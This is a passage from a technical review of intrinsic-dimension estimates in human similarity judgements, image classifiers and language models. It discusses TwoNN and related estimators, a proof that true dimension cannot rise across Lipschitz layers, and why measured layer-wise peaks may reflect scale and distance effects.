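
The number of dimensions also depends on the fitting method. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, argued that SPoSE uses an arbitrary cut-off to discard small dimensions. VICE assumes that each value is either very close to zero or drawn from a much wider range, and it estimates the uncertainty of each value. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values that are confidently above zero. On the original object data, VICE gave an average of 44 dimensions and SPoSE gave 52, but they predicted choices equally well, at 63.8% and 63.7%. For a set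 of 36 foods, VICE gave 5 dimensions and SPoSE gave 16, again with almost the same accuracy. Two analyses of the same choices can therefore differ by an amount that would look like a major finding if it appeared between people and a network.

The number of dimensions also changes with the stimulus set. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions from 1.8 million choices about 600 photographs of materials. Some of them, such as "green", describe kinds of visual properties that also appear among the object dimensions. The smaller number does not imply that human vision has fewer dimensions when people look at materials.

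Dimension counts also depend on the amount and quality of the data, which makes humans and networks harder to compare. The human count rose with the size of the dataset, but human triplet choices are expensive to collect, and noise in them can hide real dimensions. A network like VGG-16 gives the same answer every time, and researchers can simulate as many choices as they like. The two counts could therefore match even if the human space had more dimensions.

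The exact agreement at 66 dimensions between people and the two language models deserves no more weight than a difference of two or three would, because repeated fits to the same human data varied by about that much. Comparing the spaces themselves is more informative. The similarities that people derived from names and from pictures had a correlation of 0.83 in the study by Stoinski and colleagues, well above the 0.55 for people and VGG-16. The number of dimensions was almost the same within each pair, so it couldn't show how much closer one pair of spaces was than the other.

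### Perceptual quality or knowledge?

Even a perfect match between people and a model would not show that the dimensions are dimensions of mental quality. "Red" and "round" are plausible candidates, since people can tell things apart by how red or round they look. "Valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related" seem to depend on what a person knows. Explaining what an unfamiliar weapon is for doesn't change how its colour and shape look in a photograph, but it could change which object the viewer picks as the odd one out.

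Fleming and Shea raise this problem for similarity spaces in general. Researchers can build such spaces for faces, emotions and the meanings of thoughts, but in each case it remains open whether the judgements rest only on similarity in what the experiences are like. But they also think similarity data for abstract categories suggest that quality spaces may extend beyond perception, perhaps even to all conscious experience. On that view, recognising something as a weapon might have a qualitative character. Even then, the 66 dimensions would mix the qualities of seeing with those of thinking, so their number would not be the dimension of a visual quality space.

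The results for object names support a large role for knowledge. Similarities based on words correlate at 0.83 with similarities based on pictures, which means they account for about 69% of the variance. Most of the structure can therefore arise without participants seeing the objects. Some participants may have imagined what the objects look like, however, so the shared part may still include perceptual qualities.

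An experiment based on Rosenthal's approach would change a photograph in small steps and measure when people notice, rather than ask whether a gun is more like a whistle or a spoon. An object's danger or value would matter only if it affected people's ability to detect the change. Tasks that require fast responses may come closer to this than odd-one-out choices do. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) compared eight similarity tasks, with 100 online participants in each. For natural objects, the speed of visual search and of same-or-different judgements mainly reflected visual features. Sorting objects into piles mainly reflected semantic features, and choice tasks such as the odd-one-out task reflected both. The tasks differed less for abstract shapes, about which people presumably know little beyond how they look.

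Researchers can also separate the two by varying the instructions. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups made odd-one-out choices about the same 190 objects. One group judged observable properties such as size, colour and shape, another judged function and use, and a third judged where people would expect to find the objects. Giving both people and models the first instruction would make the comparison of perceptual dimensions fairer, although people might still rely on knowledge when judging the size of an object in a photograph.

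Using several photographs of each object would also help. The original model used only one, so it could not separate the properties of apples from those of a particular picture of an apple. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* addresses this by using an image network to predict the 66 values for each photograph, so a green apple and a red one can have different values for "red". A dimension that changes between photographs of the same kind of object is a better candidate for a perceptual quality than one that stays fixed, because general knowledge about apples is the same whichever apple is pictured.

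## Image classifiers: an estimated rise and fall across layers, and a proof that the true dimension cannot rise

The 70 axes fitted to VGG-16's choices do not show how the network's activations change from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues studied this in 14 image classifiers by estimating the intrinsic dimension of successive layers. The estimates rose with depth and then fell, and other researchers have since found similar curves in many networks. In 2026, Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true intrinsic dimension can never rise between the layers of such networks, so the rise in the estimates must have another cause.

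### The profile of 14 networks

All 14 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They are AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five versions of ResNet, the deepest with 152 layers. Each had already been trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. Ansuini and colleagues chose 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories (koalas, butterflies and five kinds of dog). They recorded the activation vectors at selected layers, applied TwoNN to each category separately and averaged the seven estimates. Plotting these averages against depth gives each network's layer profile.

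In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimate rose to a peak of about 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell, often to about ten in the output layer. AlexNet had a smaller rise. The number of units in each layer does not explain this shape, because in VGG-16 the estimate kept rising after the layers had begun to narrow. The peak figures are for photographs of a single category, such as koalas, not for ImageNet as a whole.

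Ansuini and colleagues had a reason to expect an intrinsic dimension of about ten at the output. If each independent direction had two settings, d directions could distinguish 2^d categories, so 1,000 categories would need about ten directions. But ten is not a strict minimum, because one curved line could pass through 1,000 separate regions, one for each category, just as a single angle can specify every hue.

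The estimates for the last hidden layer, the one before the output, came from about 2,000 photographs drawn from all the categories. They ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with lower estimates also had lower top-5 error, which is the share of new photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

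This correlation seems to hold only between different network designs. When Ansuini and colleagues trained one version of VGG-16 from 50 random starting points, the estimate did not correlate with accuracy (r = −0.003), though accuracy varied little between the runs. Doimo compared 895 ImageNet categories within a single ResNet-152 and found estimates from 13 to 29, which were hardly related to how accurately the network classified each category. The more accurate designs may have lower estimates for some other reason, so the correlation does not show that a low dimension makes a network accurate.

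### How training and data change the profile

Counting principal components gave a dimension of about 200 in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where TwoNN gave 18. The two methods also differ in how their estimates change with training. Ansuini and colleagues found that the number of principal components follows much the same curve across layers in an untrained VGG-16 with random weights as in the trained network. The TwoNN estimate is nearly flat across layers before training but clearly rises and falls after it. They concluded that training produces the rise and fall.

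Some other untrained networks do not have flat profiles. In Doimo's untrained ResNet-152, the estimate fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18. During training, the rise and fall appeared within the first 8 to 13 of 90 passes through the images. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the estimated dimension of a smaller untrained ResNet rose almost continuously with depth. Random layers can therefore change the estimate considerably, and the direction of the change depends on the network and the images.

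Recanatesi and colleagues trained this ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a simpler convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They estimated the dimension of each class at two scales. For the local estimate, they used distances to nearest neighbours. For the global estimate, they linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along these links and compared their distribution with that of points on spheres of known dimension. Both estimates rose in the early layers of the trained networks and fell in the later ones. The values were on the order of ten, in layers with up to 25,088 units.

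In the simpler network, training raised both estimates in the early layers and lowered them in the late ones. In the ResNet, training lowered the local estimate in the final layers but raised the global estimate in every layer. The global estimate already rose and fell with depth before training. So even within one network, whether training creates the rise and fall depends on whether the estimate is local or global.

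Recanatesi and colleagues also proposed a reason for the fall. Networks learn from small random batches of images, which makes the changes to their weights noisy. In a simplified two-layer network, they modelled this as random noise of variance σ² in the output weights. On average, the noise adds a penalty of

σ² Σ ‖h‖²

to the error that training minimises, where h is the hidden layer's activation vector for one image and the sum runs over all the training images. Activity in a direction that the output weights ignore does nothing to reduce the error but still adds to the penalty, so training tends to remove it. As this account predicts, adding noise to the weights during training made the dimension fall more steeply in a seven-layer network with 200 units per layer. Doubling the width of the layers in the clothing classifier, by contrast, barely changed its profile.

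The estimate also depends on what the network has to learn. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with shuffled labels that it could learn only by memorising each image. The estimate rose through the second half of the network and came close to the maximum that the output layer's ten units allow, whereas with the correct labels it fell. Doimo examined Image GPT, which learned without labels to generate images one pixel at a time. The estimate had one peak in the smallest version and two in the largest, where it fell to about 24 between the peaks and rose to about 28 at the second. A simple classifier can best recover what an image shows from the middle layers, where the estimate dips.

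Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, compared 11 sets of images. They trained six VGG and ResNet networks on two-class problems, with 1,750 images per problem, and estimated the dimension using the maximum-likelihood method with 20 neighbours. On average, the estimated dimension peaked at 29 for natural images, 57% of the way through the network, and at 21 for medical scans, 35% of the way through. For prostate scans it peaked at 6, almost at the start of the network. They suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract earlier.

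Their peak for ImageNet was 39, far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues reported. The two studies used different numbers of neighbours and different training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that the height of the peak is not a fixed property of a VGG or a ResNet.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The proof by Schulte and Rügamer begins with the operations that make up a network. A layer f is a Lipschitz map if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

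‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

L can be very large, but it must be the same for all inputs. Linear and convolutional layers are Lipschitz because multiplying activations by a fixed table of weights cannot stretch any distance by more than a fixed factor. ReLU, the usual next step, replaces negative values with zero and never increases a distance. Pooling, which combines neighbouring values, is also Lipschitz, as are the standard forms of normalisation and the shortcuts in a ResNet that add a layer's input to its output. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 5, together they stretch them by at most 15, so a stack of Lipschitz layers is also Lipschitz.

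The next step concerns the probability near a point. Let μ be the distribution of activation vectors before the layer and ν the distribution after it. Every vector within ρ of x ends up within Lρ of f(x). The ball around f(x) therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball around x:

ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).

Now take the logarithm of both sides and divide by log(Lρ). For small ρ this is a negative number, so the inequality reverses:

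log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ shrinks to zero, log L becomes negligible compared with log ρ. The left side then tends to the pointwise dimension at f(x), and the right side to the pointwise dimension at x, so the dimension after the layer is no greater than the dimension before it. The same argument applies to every layer, so the dimension never rises from one layer to the next.

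Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, which depends on how efficiently small pieces can cover a set. A square with sides of 1 can be covered by n² smaller squares with sides of 1/n. The sum of their diameters, each raised to the power s, is proportional to n^(2−s), which shrinks to zero as n grows only when s is above 2. This threshold, 2, is the square's Hausdorff dimension. A Lipschitz map makes each piece at most L times wider, so it multiplies the sum by at most L^s. A sum that shrinks to zero before the map still does so afterwards, so the Hausdorff dimension cannot rise.

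The proof needs the limit on stretching because a continuous function without one can turn a line into a square, as space-filling curves do. Some neural network operations also lack a limit, including rounding to fixed levels and keeping only the k largest values. Attention in transformers has no limit that holds for all inputs, but it has one for inputs of bounded size. The 14 classifiers do not use attention, and their inputs are pixel values, which are bounded.

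Recanatesi and colleagues found that ReLU alone raised the estimated dimension by a factor of 1.16 on average (±0.19). This conflicts with the theorem, because ReLU never increases a distance and so cannot have raised the true dimension.

### Why a constant bias cannot explain the rise

TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, but that alone cannot turn a flat or falling curve into a rising one. If it always returned half the true dimension, for example, estimates of 30 in one layer and 100 in the next would imply true dimensions of 60 and 200, which is still an impossible rise. No error that depends only on the true dimension can explain the rise, as long as a higher dimension never produces a lower estimate. The error must therefore vary between layers for other reasons, such as the shape of the manifold or how unevenly the points cover it.

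Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. If the layer at the peak really has at least 100 dimensions, then by the theorem so do all the layers before it and the images themselves. The estimates near the input would then be much too low.

The theorem also rules out one explanation of a result from Konz and Mazurowski. Across their 11 sets of images, the peak estimate was roughly double the estimate for the raw images, with a correlation of 0.89. They suggest that the network does not find the most compact description of the images because it doesn't need to. A less compact description can use more units or more straight axes, but it cannot add to the number of independent ways in which the images vary.

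Another possibility is that the data do not lie on one manifold. Photographs of koalas and of butterflies may lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions, and their average dimension might change in complicated ways. The pointwise dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on the immediate surroundings of each point, so the proof applies to each surface separately. The Hausdorff dimension of several surfaces together equals that of the highest-dimensional one, so it cannot rise either. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension for each of the seven ImageNet categories, in ResNet-34 and other networks, and the estimates still rose.

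A smaller experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows how far an estimate can be from the true dimension. They retrained the final layers of VGG-16 on computer-generated images of 40 objects, each in 36 views that differed in rotation, horizontal position and size. If an image changes smoothly with these settings, the images of one object have only a handful of dimensions. Neither the other 39 objects nor any layer of the network can increase this number. But at the fourth pooling layer, TwoNN gave about 19. With so few views of each object, an image's nearest neighbours are too far away for TwoNN to detect the small number of settings, and some may show a different object. The estimate was stable across a wide range of sample sizes, so stability alone does not show that an estimate is correct.

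### A strip too thin to detect

The estimated dimension can rise while the true dimension stays the same if the data are much thinner in some directions than in others. Imagine activation vectors spread evenly over a flat strip 1,000 units long and 0.01 units wide. Each position has two coordinates, s along the strip and t across it, so the true dimension is 2.

A sample of 1,000 points has an average gap of 1 unit along the strip. If two points are 1 unit apart lengthwise and lie on opposite edges, the distance between them is

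√(1² + 0.01²) ≈ 1.00005.

The width has almost no effect on the distances between neighbours, so TwoNN gives an estimate of about 1.

Now suppose that the next layer multiplies the position across the strip by 100,000:

f(s, t) = (s, 100,000t).

The layer turns the strip into a square with sides of 1,000. A point's nearest neighbours can now lie in any direction, so TwoNN gives an estimate of about 2. The layer is a Lipschitz map with L = 100,000, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after it.

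A much larger sample would also have revealed the width. With ten million points on the original strip, the typical gap is about 0.001, a tenth of the width, and TwoNN gives about 2 without stretching. With several thin directions, the number of points needed quickly becomes impractical.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) had already given an explanation of this kind in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They noted that the dimension of a smooth manifold cannot rise with depth, and traced the estimated rise to a direction in which the data are extremely stretched. The data look one-dimensional until the network shrinks that direction.

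Ansuini and colleagues showed the effect in real images of handwritten digits. They added a random amount of brightness, up to 100, to each image, using the same amount for every pixel in that image. This stretches the set of images along a single line. It cannot lower the true dimension, because the digits can still vary in all the ways they did before. But the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3.

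They then trained a small network on these altered digits, and it reached about 98% accuracy. The estimate now rose in the early layers and then fell, as in the large classifiers, whereas it had not risen in the early layers with the original digits. It probably rose because the early layers suppressed the brightness differences, which are useless for recognising digits, and the other differences between images then became large enough to affect the neighbour distances. If these layers removed the brightness differences completely, the true dimension may have fallen slightly while the estimate rose.

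Photographs also vary greatly in overall brightness and contrast, so a similar process could explain the rise in the networks trained on ImageNet. Cagnetta and colleagues found further support in artificial data. They started from a class label and applied random rules in several stages to generate each example. These data had no irrelevant directions of large variation, and the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth in a convolutional network.

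If the explanation is correct, the low estimates near the input should eventually increase as the sample grows and the neighbours get closer. Doimo repeated the measurement on ResNet-152 with 90,000 ImageNet photographs and still found a rise and fall across the layers. Estimates increased at smaller scales, but they increased more in the layers where they were already high. Either the thin directions near the input are too thin to detect with 90,000 photographs, or something else contributes to the rise.

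The estimated fall is open to the same doubt, because the theorem allows the true dimension to fall but does not prove that it does. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives a condition under which a map between spaces preserves intrinsic dimension. The map's Jacobian, a table of how each output responds to a tiny change in each input, must have full column rank, which means that every tiny change in the input affects the output. This only needs to hold for changes along the manifold. A layer could therefore shrink the data's spread in dozens of directions until TwoNN can no longer detect them, without removing any of them. The fall from about 100 to about 12 could be a real loss of dimensions, a reduced spread along dimensions that remain, or both.

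### What the estimates may track

If a layer adds a similar amount to every distance, instead of multiplying them all by the same factor, TwoNN's ratio moves towards 1 and the estimate rises. For example, neighbours at distances of 1 and 1.05 give an estimate of about 20. Adding 4 to both distances makes them 5 and 5.05, which raises the estimate to about 100.

Schulte and Rügamer think this produces the estimated rise and fall across layers. In AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the average distances to the first five neighbours grew and shrank by similar amounts from layer to layer. They also tested two other explanations, the number of units and the average angle between activation vectors, but neither changed with the estimated dimension.

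They did find a close match with an entropy measure. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance on principal axis i, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Like the participation ratio, the entropy is high when the variance is spread evenly over many axes. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.87, whereas three equal variances give 1.10. The entropy rose and fell across the layers of the four convolutional networks and three vision transformers much as the estimated dimension did. The two curves also resemble each other in language models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates may really reflect how evenly variance is spread over straight axes. The theorem allows this evenness to increase with depth.

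But the spread of variance cannot fully explain the TwoNN estimates. The Gaussian cloud that Ansuini and colleagues matched to the last hidden layer of VGG-16 had essentially the same entropy as the real activations but a far higher TwoNN estimate. The number of principal components, another measure of that spread, had the same profile in trained and untrained networks, while the TwoNN profile changed. Schulte and Rügamer used trained networks, and repeating their comparison in untrained ones would show whether entropy also changes with training. Evenly spread variance may help raise the estimate from one layer to the next, but the estimate also depends on how the points are arranged within that spread.

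### Dimension at a stated scale

One defense of the layer profile is that the true dimension is the wrong quantity to care about. Recanatesi and colleagues point out that a sheet of paper is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules but two-dimensional for someone who wants to draw on it, and both numbers are correct. Similarly, TwoNN may be correctly counting the directions in which activations vary appreciably at the scale of the sample. That number can rise with depth, as it does when a layer widens the thin strip.

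This is a strong reply, because the true dimension of image data also depends on a choice of scale. Stored images have a limited number of pixels, each with a limited number of brightness levels, so only finitely many images are possible. A finite set has an intrinsic dimension of zero if the radius in the definition shrinks to zero. Schulte and Rügamer avoid this result by treating pixels as a technical approximation to light, which varies continuously. That is reasonable, but like the defender, they are ignoring the smallest scales because those scales do not matter for the question at hand.

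The theorem is a geometric version of Clark's point that lost information cannot reappear later. Even very thin directions count when we ask how many independent differences between images could still affect a network's output, because a later layer may widen them. We can ignore these directions if we only want to know which differences dominate the similarities within a given layer.

An estimate of dimension is meaningful only with a stated scale, and a distance alone is not enough, because a distance of 1 may be tiny in one layer and huge in the next. Doimo and colleagues used the second and fourth nearest neighbours among 90,000 images in every layer, which fixes the share of the images in each neighbourhood rather than its radius. Ansuini and colleagues sampled 450 of the 500 photographs in a category in each run, so their peak of 100 to 120 describes the scale of the two nearest neighbours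 among 450 photographs. At the peak of Doimo's profile, the estimate kept changing with scale, so no single number describes that layer's dimension.

For representations with a built-in symmetry, *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) proposes two checks to make before interpreting such an estimate as a dimension. The neighbour ratios should follow the distribution the method assumes, and the estimate should stay stable when the scale changes. Both checks would be useful for image classifiers too, though the images of 40 objects show that an estimate can pass the stability check and still be far from the true dimension.

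Estimates from small, noisy samples are especially unreliable. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test with 500 points, as many as Ansuini and colleagues had for each category, on spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, with slight noise in every direction. When the true dimension was 1, TwoNN estimated 18.7. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are about 0.013 apart on average, while the noise had a scale of 0.05, so the distances between nearest neighbours would mostly reflect the noise. The researchers marked all their estimates of intrinsic dimension as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them. Small, irrelevant differences between photographs could have a similar effect in the classifiers, even though they have no such added noise.

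Researchers have responded to the theorem in different ways. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) accepts that rising estimates can reflect distance ratios and the expansion of a representation. It uses the profiles of convolutional networks to study geometry and how much an estimate depends on its calibration. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) cites the proof as a challenge to the idea that estimates follow the true dimension. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), published in October, still describes TwoNN estimates for a language model's layers as numbers of local degrees of freedom.

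Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test for future estimators, that the estimate should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is a fair test for a method that claims to measure the true dimension, but a method that correctly measured dimension at a fixed scale would fail it whenever a layer widened a thin strip.

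## Language models: a middle-layer peak that depends on what is counted

An image classifier turns each photograph into one activation vector per layer, so a set of photographs gives a set of points at each layer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for every token at every layer. Researchers must therefore choose which of these vectors to use before they can estimate a dimension.

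### Which vectors to use

One option is to measure the dimension of the embeddings of the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of usually tens of thousands of tokens. An embedding is the vector that the model stores for a token and feeds into the first layer. "Bank" has the same embedding after "river" as after "savings". The dimension of the set of embeddings therefore describes how the tokens are arranged before the model has processed any text.

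In later layers, a token's vector also depends on the tokens around it. A researcher can collect the vectors of all the tokens in a single text to see how the model's state varies from token to token.

A third option is to take only the last token's vector from each of many texts. In a model that predicts the next token, each vector can depend only on its own token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. This gives one point per text, the closest match to one point per photograph. Some researchers instead average the vectors of each text, or pool the tokens of many texts.

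### The peak and what shuffling does to it

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations in five models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, divided them into groups of 10,000 and applied Gride, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours.

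The estimates were on the order of ten. In four models they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layer, lower than the first except in OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models tested at that length.

Cheng and colleagues then shuffled all the tokens in each collection before cutting it into sequences, which kept the frequency of each token but destroyed grammar and meaning. On the shuffled text, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak on normal text either. In Pythia, whose developers released versions saved during training, the peak grew as training went on.

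Shuffling the text lowers the estimate, even though shuffled text is less constrained than English. The peak must therefore depend on what a trained model does with meaningful text, not just on how many ways the input varies.

To investigate the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's states. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering a sentence's length and words, but they reached or approached their best accuracy at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense and whether it described events in a plausible order. Different models also tended to place the same texts close together at their peaks.

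Models whose peak started earlier predicted the next token better (the rank correlation between starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). The evidence that higher peaks go with better prediction was weaker (a correlation of −0.46 with prediction error, p = 0.09). Both figures come from 15 combinations of five models and three text collections, so they rest on few independent cases.

### Averages and pooled tokens

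A year earlier, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, had found a peak when they represented each sequence by the average of its token vectors. They mainly studied image models and ESM-2, a family of protein models trained to fill in missing amino acids. For 25,299 proteins, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers. Other researchers had obtained estimates of 6 to 12 by comparing protein sequences without a network, which suggests that the low estimates reflect something about the proteins themselves.

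The two teams disagree about where in the network meaning appears. Valeriani and colleagues found that related proteins were most often neighbours in the layers after the peak, where intrinsic dimension was low. In a preliminary test on text, Llama 2 had three peaks, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first dip. Cheng and colleagues found that information about meaning was already available at the peak.

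Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method, since Valeriani and colleagues used averages instead of last tokens and counted neighbours instead of training classifiers. A trained classifier can find one direction that carries sentiment even if the states vary far more in other directions, whereas neighbours mostly depend on the directions that vary most. Information about meaning could therefore be present at the peak but shape the distances only after it. Similarly, a decoder can recover colours from activity in brain area V1, although that activity does not reflect human colour space.

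Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, pooled token vectors from randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer. The estimates again rose and then fell with depth in all six models. The table gives each model's highest estimate, excluding the embedding layer.

| Model | Width | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
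| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Mabrok emphasises how similar the TwoNN peaks are, at only 1–3% of the width. But TwoNN increasingly underestimates dimensions above about 20, so it could make quite different dimensions look alike. Within each model family, the larger model also had the higher peak on both estimators. These values are of the same order as those of Cheng and colleagues, but they measure something different because they include the variation between words in the same passage.

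### Harder sentences and longer ones

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether more complex sentences give higher estimates of intrinsic dimension. They applied TwoNN to the last-token representations of English sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

One comparison used chains of clauses that differed only in their conjunctions. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" lists two events, but replacing "and" with "that" makes the second clause part of what the blacksmith is babbling. In all six models, the version with "that" had a clearly higher estimated dimension from some point in the network onwards, usually during or just before the peak for ordinary text. Both sets of sentences draw on the same nouns and verbs, so the difference must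 come from how the models process them.

Another comparison used sentences that people find hard because a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". Their estimated intrinsic dimension was higher than that of easier sentences such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", but only up to about the peak. In later layers the two curves merged, and in four of the six models their order reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from measuring only the last token, which is inside the extra clause in the easier sentence but outside it in the harder one.

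The third comparison was between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold" does not make clear who gave birth, whereas "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" does. The ambiguous sentences generally had slightly higher estimates.

The estimates also varied with the length of the text. They were highest for ordinary text in 100-word sequences, lower for the 18-word chains of clauses, and lower still for the shorter sentences. A single figure for a language model's dimension therefore means little without the length and kind of text used to estimate it.

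### The same word or different words

Estimates from last tokens also depend on how many different words the texts end with. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* used sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000.

In most layers, passages that end in the same noun form a tight cluster. Suppose there are N passages and n different nouns, so each noun ends m = N/n passages. At scale k, Gride compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)-th. If k is less than m, both neighbours usually belong to the same cluster, and the estimate describes how context changes the state for one noun. If k/2 is at least m, there are too few passages with the same noun to supply either neighbour, so the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged. The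 change from one to the other begins at

n = N/k.

For example, with 100 nouns and 100 passages ending in each, the 16 nearest neighbours of a passage can all end in the same noun as it does, but at least 413 of the 512 nearest must end in other nouns. In all eight models tested, which had 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the change occurred where the formula predicts.

The number of different words sampled can reverse a comparison between nouns and prepositions. With 10,000 samples of each and k = 128, nouns had higher estimates in nearly every layer. But the noun samples included over 2,600 different words, with about four samples per noun, while the preposition samples included only about 43, with about 230 samples per preposition. The noun estimate therefore mostly reflected differences between nouns, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected differences between contexts of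 the same preposition. With 25 words of each kind and 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

This problem does not explain the middle-layer peak, which appeared both within clusters and between them. A second, sharper peak near the final layer appeared only when the number of nouns was close to N/k, and the researchers consider it an artefact. In the last layers the clusters loosen, so neighbourhoods that had contained one noun start to include others, and the estimate rises sharply.

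The late peaks in the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied could partly have the same cause. Each sequence ended at its twentieth token, so common final tokens probably recurred many times and rare ones appeared only once. The drop after shuffling is harder to explain this way, because shuffling preserves token frequencies, so the final tokens remain about equally varied.

### Why the strict dimension is zero

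Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension of a language model's states is zero in every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many sequences of any given length, and all sequences can be numbered by listing those with one token, then those with two, and so on. A model without randomness gives each token in each sequence exactly one state per layer, so the possible states can be numbered too. Any set whose points can be numbered has a Hausdorff dimension of zero.

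The pointwise dimension is also zero. If a state occurs with probability c, a ball around it contains at least that much probability, however small its radius r. For small r,

log μ(B(x, r)) / log r ≤ log c / log r,

and the right side tends to zero as r shrinks.

The result conflicts with the measured peak even more directly than the Lipschitz theorem does, because a dimension that is zero in every layer cannot rise or fall. But it has little bearing on the scales that researchers can measure. A ring of a million dots also has a strict dimension of zero, yet TwoNN would give about 1 for a random sample of a thousand of them. Similarly, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so researchers cannot tell from a sample of 10,000 texts that the full set is finite.

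Schulte and Rügamer apply this result to text but not to images, because there is no continuum of tokens between "cat" and "dog". This also makes it hard to build a quality space for text from just-noticeable differences, because the smallest change to a text is one token, and that can change its meaning completely.

### Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

A finite set of points can resemble a smooth surface at the scale of the gaps between them. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested token by token whether embeddings do so in models including Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The tokens that failed include ordinary words such as "Georgia", "Environmental" and "reckless" and the fragment "uddled", all with p-values below 0.001. According to Mabrok, they concluded that neither a manifold nor a fibre bundle, a more general kind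 of smooth space, describes the embeddings well.

If the space around some tokens is irregular, the number of neighbours may not grow with distance as TwoNN assumes. TwoNN will still produce an estimate for the vocabulary, but that estimate may not correspond to any actual dimension.

Mabrok argues that a smooth manifold emerges once the model starts to combine tokens with their context. The maximum-likelihood estimate was inflated in the embedding layer but stayed close to the TwoNN estimate from the next layer on. This agreement is weak support, because both estimators use ratios of neighbour distances, and anything that distorts those ratios would bias both estimates. Applying the token-by-token test to later layers would be more informative.

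### Growing distances and the spread of variance

If the peak is not a rise in the true dimension, changes in the distances between states could explain it. Schulte and Rügamer measured Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia on the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia sequences. In the early layers, the distances between states grew as the Gride estimate rose. The nearest neighbours moved away by about as much as the 64th nearest, which raises the estimate, as it does in image classifiers. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

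As in the classifiers, neither the number of units (4,096 in every layer) nor the average angle between states explains this. But the length of the activation vectors grew in much the same way as the distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the models add information about each text's context to its last token, which moves the states of different texts apart.

A layer can lengthen all the distances by similar amounts if it moves the states in new directions. Suppose a text's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.1, which on their own give an estimate of about 10. The next layer then adds a component to each state, in directions perpendicular to all the existing variation, and the added components of any two texts are 2 apart. By Pythagoras, the distances become

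√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.236 and √(1.1² + 2²) ≈ 2.283,

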